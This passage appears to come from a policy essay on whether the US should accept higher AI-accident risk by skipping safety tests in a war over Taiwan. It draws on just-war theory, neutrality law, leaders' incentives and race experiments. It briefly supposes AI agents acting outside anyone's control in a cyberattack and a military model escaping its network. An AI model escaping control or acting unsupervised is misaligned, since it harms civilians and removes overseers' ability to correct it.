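The obvious problem is in the bottom two rows, but nobody can require the consent of every person exposed to every risk. A driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, and if each of them had a veto there would be no traffic. Hansson argues in other work that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk, which is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Roads come reasonably close to such a system, since the pedestrian also rides buses, buys food that came by truck, and can vote for lower speed limits.

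If the United States accepts a higher risk of AI accidents to win a war, it could also expose people in neutral countries such as Kenya to that risk. Kenya does not impose a similar risk on Americans, has no say in the rules governing the technology, and would gain little from many of the wars in which the United States might use it. An agreement under which every country tested its models to the same standard would be fairer, since each would accept some risk from the others in return for limits on that risk.

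The size of the risk matters too. For each person on Earth, a tenth of a percentage point is a one in 1,000 chance of being killed. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats one in 10,000 per year as the most that an industrial activity should normally impose on a member of the public. One decision to skip six weeks of tests would expose everyone to as much risk as ten years at that limit.

### People who have not been born

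Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and one that kills everybody. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the first war's survivors could rebuild and civilization might continue for an enormously long time. Even at 100 million births a year, fewer than today, 100 billion people would be born over the next thousand years, about 12 times as many as are alive now.

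It is not obvious that anyone owes future people anything. If humanity dies out, they will never exist, and it is hard to see how a government can wrong somebody who never exists. Parfit's *non-identity problem* is a related puzzle about people who will exist. A war changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations almost no one alive would have existed if the war had gone differently. Suppose a loss of control over AI left those people poor and powerless but with lives worth living. They could not say that American haste had made them worse off, because without it they would not have been born.

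Parfit concluded that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody. McMahan similarly says in his 2016 chapter that preventing a policy that would greatly lower future quality of life could be a just cause for war, even if the policy would be worse for no one who ever lives. If such effects can help justify a war, they should also be able to count against a way of fighting one. This argument applies more clearly to future people who would live badly than to people who would never live because of extinction. Lazar calls it an open question how far ahead one must look when judging a war's consequences.

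The case for counting outsiders doesn't depend on how we value future people, since more than six billion outsiders are already alive. Counting future people would raise the stakes, but it wouldn't only favor caution, because they would also be the main victims of a permanent tyranny.

### Supreme emergency

Winston Churchill used the phrase "supreme emergency" in December 1939, when he wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to stop iron ore from reaching Germany. He told his colleagues that small nations "must not tie our hands when we are fighting for their rights," and that the letter of the law should not obstruct the people defending it.

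Michael Walzer turned the phrase into a doctrine in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He held that a community may override civilians' immunity, even by attacking them deliberately, when it faces a danger that is imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* restates his conditions as three: the state is the victim of aggression, it is about to lose, and defeat would bring extreme and widespread violations of fundamental human rights. Walzer thought, with some hesitation, that Britain met these conditions when it stood almost alone against the Nazis and could strike back only by bombing German cities. He thought it no longer met them by the later years of the war, when most of the bombing took place. He also did not accept Churchill's claim about Norway, because Britain was not yet close to defeat.

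The philosopher Tony Coady objects that the doctrine favors states. Lowy explains in *Tony Coady on Michael Walzer* that Walzer's emergency involves a danger to an established political community. Coady asks why a persecuted people without a state could not claim the same exemption, and he expects leaders to declare emergencies too readily. He prefers a ban on killing innocent people with no exceptions. Nathanson (2012) similarly argues in *The supreme emergency exception* that Walzer's rules would be a strong basis for condemning all terrorism if they did not include the exception.

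Daniel Statman asks why, if a nation facing destruction may kill many thousands of innocent people, a nation facing something slightly less terrible may not deliberately kill even one. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer by arguing that the exemption is tightly limited. That helps against Coady's fear of abuse if leaders respect the limits, but Statman finds such a sharp limit hard to explain.

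If China invaded, Taiwan would come closest to meeting the conditions. It would be the victim of aggression and might be close to defeat, but it is less certain to meet the third condition. In 2022 China's ambassador to France said that people in Taiwan would need "re-education" after unification, and China has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs in Xinjiang under a similar name. If Taiwan could expect the same treatment, it would have a serious claim. If it could expect what happened in Hong Kong, it would lose its freedom but suffer nothing like Nazi rule, and it probably would not meet the condition.

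The United States would not meet the third condition on its own account, because Americans would keep their government and rights. It could invoke the doctrine only for Taiwan's sake, so Taiwan's judgment of the danger would matter more than Washington's. China would fail the first condition if it had started the war. Its leaders would deny that, since they regard Taiwan as Chinese territory, and they might sincerely describe the end of Communist rule as the end of the nation. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether the doctrine must also be available to enemies. If it is, each side could cite it to justify fielding an untested model.

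The supreme emergency doctrine may also not cover accidents. Walzer designed it for deliberate killing, and a government that rushes its AI does not intend the deaths an accident would cause. It would need an exemption only if the risk were disproportionate. Neu argues in *The supreme emergency of war* that Walzer drew the line in the wrong place, and that leaders already face a supreme emergency when they have moral reasons to do something that will foreseeably kill innocent people. On that view, accepting more AI risk could qualify, but so could many ordinary bombing raids, which would make supreme emergencies much less exceptional.

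A larger obstacle is that the danger would reach every community, whereas the bombing of German cities did not endanger distant countries such as Peru. Walzer was inclined to think that a threat to a single nation could be enough to excuse terrible acts, because he believed that political communities have great value to their members. But if that value can excuse such acts, it must also count against an act that endangers all communities, including the one it is supposed to save.

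Nuclear deterrence is the best counterexample. Walzer described it as a response to a permanent supreme emergency and reluctantly accepted it, although a failure would devastate countries uninvolved in the conflict. He accepted it because the threat was meant to stop nuclear weapons from being used, so the danger it created was of roughly the same kind as the danger it prevented. By contrast, fielding an untested AI model to hold Taiwan would normally put everyone at risk to save one community.

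### What the law says

A Hague convention of 1907 declares the territory of neutral powers inviolable. Its drafters were thinking mainly of armies marching through. Nauru, a Pacific island state, later argued that neutrality also protects a country from damage that crosses its border when a belligerent uses a weapon elsewhere. If that is right, an AI accident that wrecked Brazil's power grid might violate Brazil's neutrality even if nobody had aimed at it.

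The International Court of Justice (1996) had Nauru's argument before it when it gave its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The court held that neutrality, "whatever its content", applies in every international armed conflict, whatever the weapons, but it did not say whether Nauru had described the content of neutrality correctly. It also did not decide whether neutrality rules out any weapon whose effects a belligerent cannot keep within the territories of the states at war, as some states thought.

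A second legal duty, set out in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), is to take "all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack" to spare civilians. China is a party to the protocol. The United States has not ratified it but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Testing a model before using it to choose targets is such a precaution, though a government could argue that six weeks of testing is not feasible during a battle. The rule also covers only attacks, and a model that escaped from a logistics network might cause enormous harm without taking part in one.

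The 1996 opinion comes closest to addressing the problem of shared loss. The judges said that the destructive power of nuclear weapons "cannot be contained in either space or time," and that using them would seriously endanger future generations. They considered it imperative to take this into account, and did so without settling Parfit's puzzles. Some states had argued that the risk of escalation was so great that no nuclear response could ever be proportionate. The court declined to quantify the risk and said only that states must bear it in mind when they judge what self-defense allows.

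The judges split seven to seven on the main question, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court held that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of war, but that it could not say whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival was in danger. The seven who voted against disagreed among themselves, and three of them had also rejected the finding that international law contains no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons.

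An advisory opinion does not bind anyone, and this one concerned weapons that governments use on purpose. Even so, a government that wanted to justify a dangerous AI system would probably cite the exception for survival. The exception would help the United States very little in a war over Taiwan, because US survival would not be at stake. The court's reasoning refers to a state's right to defend itself when *its* survival is at stake, which does not clearly extend to an ally's. Taiwan's survival would be at stake, but most governments do not recognize it as a state. The court also left the question open rather than giving permission.

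### What neutral countries might gain

Churchill's argument about Norway was partly right, since a German victory would have been terrible for small countries. (Germany invaded Norway the day after Britain laid the mines, though it had planned the invasion well before.) Successful resistance can protect people who take no part in it. McMahan notes that Ukraine's defense has made other aggressors more cautious, and cites economist Paul Krugman's view that Russia's failures there have reduced the chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Hurka also counts deterrence among the benefits that can make a just war proportionate. If China failed to take Taiwan, countries such as Vietnam might be safer.

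Neutral countries have so many people that even a small benefit to each person would matter a great deal. If an American defeat would be 1 percent as bad as catastrophe for each person outside the United States, China and Taiwan, then counting everyone equally, the most added risk that a ten-point gain could justify would rise from 0.017 percentage points to about 0.095. To reach the 0.2 points that Washington could accept on its own account, defeat would have to be about 2.3 percent as bad as catastrophe for these people. That is slightly higher than the figure assumed for Americans, and it is hard to believe that defeat would be that bad for most people in Africa or Latin America. Dozens of governments endorse Beijing's claim to Taiwan and might not regard China's defeat as a benefit.

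Neutral countries also bear the risk from China's models, whatever the United States does. They might therefore want the American model deployed quickly, but only if that would prevent the use of a more dangerous Chinese one. They may also doubt that China is bound to take the risk. Rendall and colleagues observe that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence.

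A government that believes it is accepting a higher risk of AI accidents partly for the benefit of others can ask some of them whether they accept it too. This would be hard to do in the third week of a war, but the Navy's AI War Council is supposed to prepare its wartime rules in advance, so there should be time to ask before a war starts. Japan and the Philippines might accept more risk than Brazil would, because they are closer to the fighting and depend on American protection. Asking would reveal something about American plans, and the answers might be unwelcome.

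## Why leaders may accept more risk than their countries should

A president, a party leader or a few officials decide on the public's behalf whether to skip safety tests. They know more than the public does and want partly different things. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, with the leader as the agent and the public as the principal.

### Gambling for resurrection

Downs and Rocke (1994) applied this idea to war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. The public cannot see most of the intelligence or advice a leader receives, so it judges largely by results and removes leaders who lose. That threat discourages foolish wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to fight on. The leader would be removed after making peace and would face nothing worse after a larger defeat, so he or she can only gain by continuing. This is called *gambling for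 resurrection*. The owners of a failing bank do much the same when they make very risky loans, because they keep any gains while other people bear most of the losses.

Results are an especially poor guide to whether a leader was right to skip AI tests. Even if skipping them raises the chance of catastrophe to 3 percent, as in the earlier example, catastrophe is avoided 97 times out of 100. The public would then see a leader who fielded a new model and perhaps won the war, and might never learn what the risk had been.

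*War and Punishment* (Goemans 2000) studies how leaders' expectations about their own fates affect when they end wars. A democratic leader who loses a war usually just loses office. A dictator with a strong enough police force may survive a modest defeat. Goemans was most worried about rulers in between, who have repressed enough people to make enemies but not enough to be safe from them. Even a modest defeat could cost such rulers their freedom or their lives, so they have little more to lose by risking a disastrous one.

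His main example is Germany in the First World War. In January 1917 its leaders approved unrestricted submarine attacks on shipping. The navy's chief of staff had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons a month would force Britain to make peace within five months, before American troops could affect the war. The chancellor feared bringing the United States into the war, but he gave way. The United States declared war in April, and Britain fought on. The leaders' fear for their own positions may explain the gamble, but they may simply have believed the navy's figures.

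Data on leaders' fates show that the fear can be reasonable. About 8 percent of leaders who left office in a regular way, such as by losing an election, suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80 percent of those who lost office irregularly, as in a coup. These figures cover leaders in general, not only those who lost wars. In a sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010, leaders who bore responsibility for the war were more likely than others to face punishment if it went badly, and less likely to make concessions.

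### When defeat means death

A leader who cares only about surviving, and expects to die if the country loses, has a C of 0, because a catastrophe would also kill the leader and so be no worse than defeat. In the same example, haste raises the leader's chance of survival from 49.5 to 58.2 percent. Skipping the tests is therefore rational for the leader, but it is bad for the country if the country's C is above 4.35. If the country's C is 49, skipping the tests harms it almost as much as going from certain victory to certain defeat.

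How much risk this leader would accept also depends heavily on who is winning. With an even chance of victory, the leader would accept up to 16.5 percentage points of added risk to raise that chance by ten points. With only a 10 percent chance of victory, the leader would accept up to 49.5 points for the same gain, because it would double the leader's chance of staying alive.

Few leaders are in quite this position. The next table assumes that a leader cares only about staying alive and staying in office, and values life after a peaceful removal 90 percent as much as life in power. The other numbers come from the example with even odds.

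| Chance that defeat kills the leader | Leader's C | Most added risk the leader would accept for a ten-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 1.0 percentage point |
| 10% | 4.3 | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 0.8 | 7.0 points |
| 80% | 0.2 | 12.1 points |
| 100% | 0 | 16.5 points |

A one-in-ten chance of death is enough to make the gamble attractive to a leader. An American president would face disgrace at worst, so the top row applies, and in the example the president should wait for the tests. But even this president would accept about five times as much added risk as a country with a C of 49 should.

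A Chinese leader's position is harder to judge. The Communist Party eased Hua Guofeng out of power around 1980 without jailing him, and kept Zhao Ziyang under house arrest from 1989 until he died in 2005. Neither man had started and lost a war over Taiwan, so a leader who did might expect worse treatment.

Leaders have more reason to stop fighting if they have somewhere safe to go. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, calls exile a "golden parachute" and mentions Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, who retired to Hawaii. In another paper, Krcmaric contrasts Idi Amin of Uganda, who fled in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia, with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who fought until he was killed in 2011 although several states had offered him sanctuary. Some commentators think Gaddafi feared international prosecution. An offer of safety therefore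 helps only if the leader believes it will last. China's leader seems unlikely to retire abroad, so the most useful assurances would probably have to come from colleagues at home.

Lower-ranking officials have a weaker form of the same incentive. The Navy wants to move decisions about AI risk to the lowest level, where an officer might worry mainly about blame. If a ship sank while a better model was still in testing, investigators would ask who had delayed the model, but after a catastrophe there might be no investigation. In peacetime, officials often have the opposite incentive, because an accident is easier to notice than the harm from a delay.

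### Seeing oneself as losing

Leaders may also take more risk than is good even for themselves. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published *prospect theory*, which describes how people actually choose between gambles. People tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and often take more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In one experiment, 80 percent of subjects preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92 percent preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble lost more on average.

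In a war over Taiwan, both governments might see themselves as losing. Americans would compare the outcome with the self-governing Taiwan that existed before the war. Chinese leaders regard the island as already theirs, so failing to take it could feel like a loss rather than a missed gain.

But Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to avoid gambling when a large loss is very unlikely. Most subjects preferred losing 5 pounds for certain to a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, which is why people buy insurance. The Taiwan decision combines a likely defeat, which encourages gambling, with an unlikely catastrophe, which encourages caution, and the theory does not clearly predict which would prevail. Kahneman and Tversky also noted that people sometimes ignore very unlikely outcomes altogether. A leader who ignored the chance of catastrophe would see only the reason to gamble.

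The basic results mostly held up in a 2020 replication with about 4,000 people in 19 countries. Politicians seem to show the same patterns. When Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) tested 154 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, whether a choice was described in terms of gains or losses strongly affected the risks they took. But these were hypothetical choices with stated probabilities. A wartime leader has to guess the odds, hears from many advisers and has weeks to think.

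Real cases are hard to interpret because prospect theory and self-interest often predict the same thing. In April 1980 President Jimmy Carter approved a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. It failed, and eight servicemen died. The political scientist Rose McDermott uses prospect theory to explain the decision, since Carter's position had been worsening for months. But he was also running for reelection and stood to gain a great deal from a dramatic success, so self-interest could explain the decision too.

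### An experiment with a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, directly tested what makes people cut corners in a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 participants. Their average age was 28.5, and 44 percent were South African.

Each player ran an imaginary company against one other player. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. If both chose safe development, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose unsafe development, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won another 100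 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

The winner, or each player in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

This maximum had only a modest effect. Players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when it was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The 10 percent group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare only the 60 and 90 percent groups, and found practically no difference between them. One reason may be that a player needed only a small lead to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with the 90 percent maximum, a single unsafe round carried only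 a 10 percent risk.

Players' personal attitudes to risk did not predict whether they developed unsafely either. Before the race, each player had picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed sum to a large gap between the two payoffs.

In the main analysis, the opponent's previous move was the best predictor of whether a player would choose unsafe development. If the opponent had just chosen it, the player's odds of doing the same more than doubled, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. In the preregistered analysis, though, this effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance, and the player's own previous move was a better predictor.

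The evidence about race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simpler versions of the main analysis, players who were behind were no more likely to choose unsafe development. The expected effect was significant in only one version, and only for rounds after both players had been safe. In those rounds, each step behind was associated with about a one-third increase in the odds of an unsafe choice. This is consistent with prospect theory, but also with ordinary calculation, since a player who is behind needs faster steps to catch up. The findings about opponents and position came from exploratory analyses, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as cause and effect.

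The experiment provides little evidence about shared losses because a player who lost the race could not suffer a setback, however recklessly the winner had behaved. In the Taiwan case, losing the race would not protect anyone from a catastrophe. Players facing a shared danger might be more careful, because they could hurt someone else, or less careful, because they could not escape the danger by holding back. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's shortcuts when they can see them, though governments at war would often have to guess what shortcuts a rival was taking.

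### What officials advised in RAND's exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put some real officials in a more realistic setting. Groups spend two hours advising an imaginary president during a crisis over AGI. RAND's Girven says that by late 2025, policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders had taken part in 52 runs of nine scenarios.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario that began with intelligence that China was spending $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had already built AGI and asked the government for help. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action, which would have required "short-circuiting" the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about China than about threats to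 humanity wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

These participants did not risk losing office or their lives, so personal danger cannot explain their advice. People with no selfish reason to hurry may still recommend hurrying if they believe that being first is decisive. The summary doesn't show that this belief caused the advice, since people who already favor confrontation may also be more willing to believe in a decisive lead.

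*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), a companion report on a different scenario, describes four runs in which a cyberattack turned out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controlled. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them senior, and the rest were analysts. Before they knew who was responsible, participants saw two incompatible responses. They would need to act first around Taiwan if China had attacked, but would need China's help to contain the AI agents if the agents had acted alone. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them toward more aggressive action. During a war over Taiwan, officials would probably be even quicker to suspect China.

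Governments could weaken the belief that a lead in AI would be decisive by making such a lead less decisive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival reaching AGI first. They draw on the Cold War, when changes in the nuclear rivalry made it more stable. A navy whose networks could survive attacks by a better Chinese model would have less need to rush its own model into use.

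### What holds leaders back

Advisers can tell a leader what harm a gamble might do. *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) argues that the risks of war depend partly on the balance of experience between leaders and their advisers. It compares the American wars with Iraq in 1991 and 2003, in which George H. W. Bush and his son George W. Bush relied on several of the same advisers. The father had run the CIA and could judge their plans better than his less experienced son could. Every president would lack experience with a new AI model and so, like the son, would be less able to judge advisers' plans for using it.

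Autocrats may get worse advice. *Rulers and Generals* (Kedziora and Stone, 2009) argues that autocrats struggle to make binding commitments to their generals, which keeps the generals from using their expertise in battle. In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice chairman of its top military commission. An officer who remembers this may hesitate to report that an AI model the leader wants has failed its tests. War makes frank advice harder to get in any political system, because fewer people have access to secret information, they have less time, and dissent can look like disloyalty.

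Subordinates can also refuse to carry out a reckless order. In March 1945, six weeks before he killed himself, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's bridges, factories and power stations. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, worked to obstruct the order, and many local officials, who expected to go on living in Germany, ignored it. But an order to skip a safety test looks routine, so fewer people would think it worth disobeying.

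Legislatures can restrain leaders most easily before a war begins. Congress could require a minimum amount of testing by statute, which the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. It would be much less likely to do so once Americans were dying. Three days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, both houses authorized the president to use force, with only one vote against. China's legislature has never voted down a bill proposed by the leadership.

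Allies can keep their influence during a war. In late 1950, after President Harry Truman suggested publicly that the United States might use atomic bombs in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to object. Truman told Attlee that he hoped never to have to use them. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would depend heavily on bases in Japan, so the Japanese government could demand a say in how they used AI. But Japanese officials would have to know about the decision first, and Taiwan's government might be pressing for speed.

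A leader's wish to survive restrains them only if they could survive defeat. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba rather than risk nuclear war, though it looked like a humiliation. Colleagues removed him two years later, partly because of Cuba, but they gave him a pension and he died of natural causes in 1971. A leader who started a war over Taiwan and was losing it might not expect such gentle treatment, and would have less reason to fear a catastrophe more than defeat as the war went on and killed more people.
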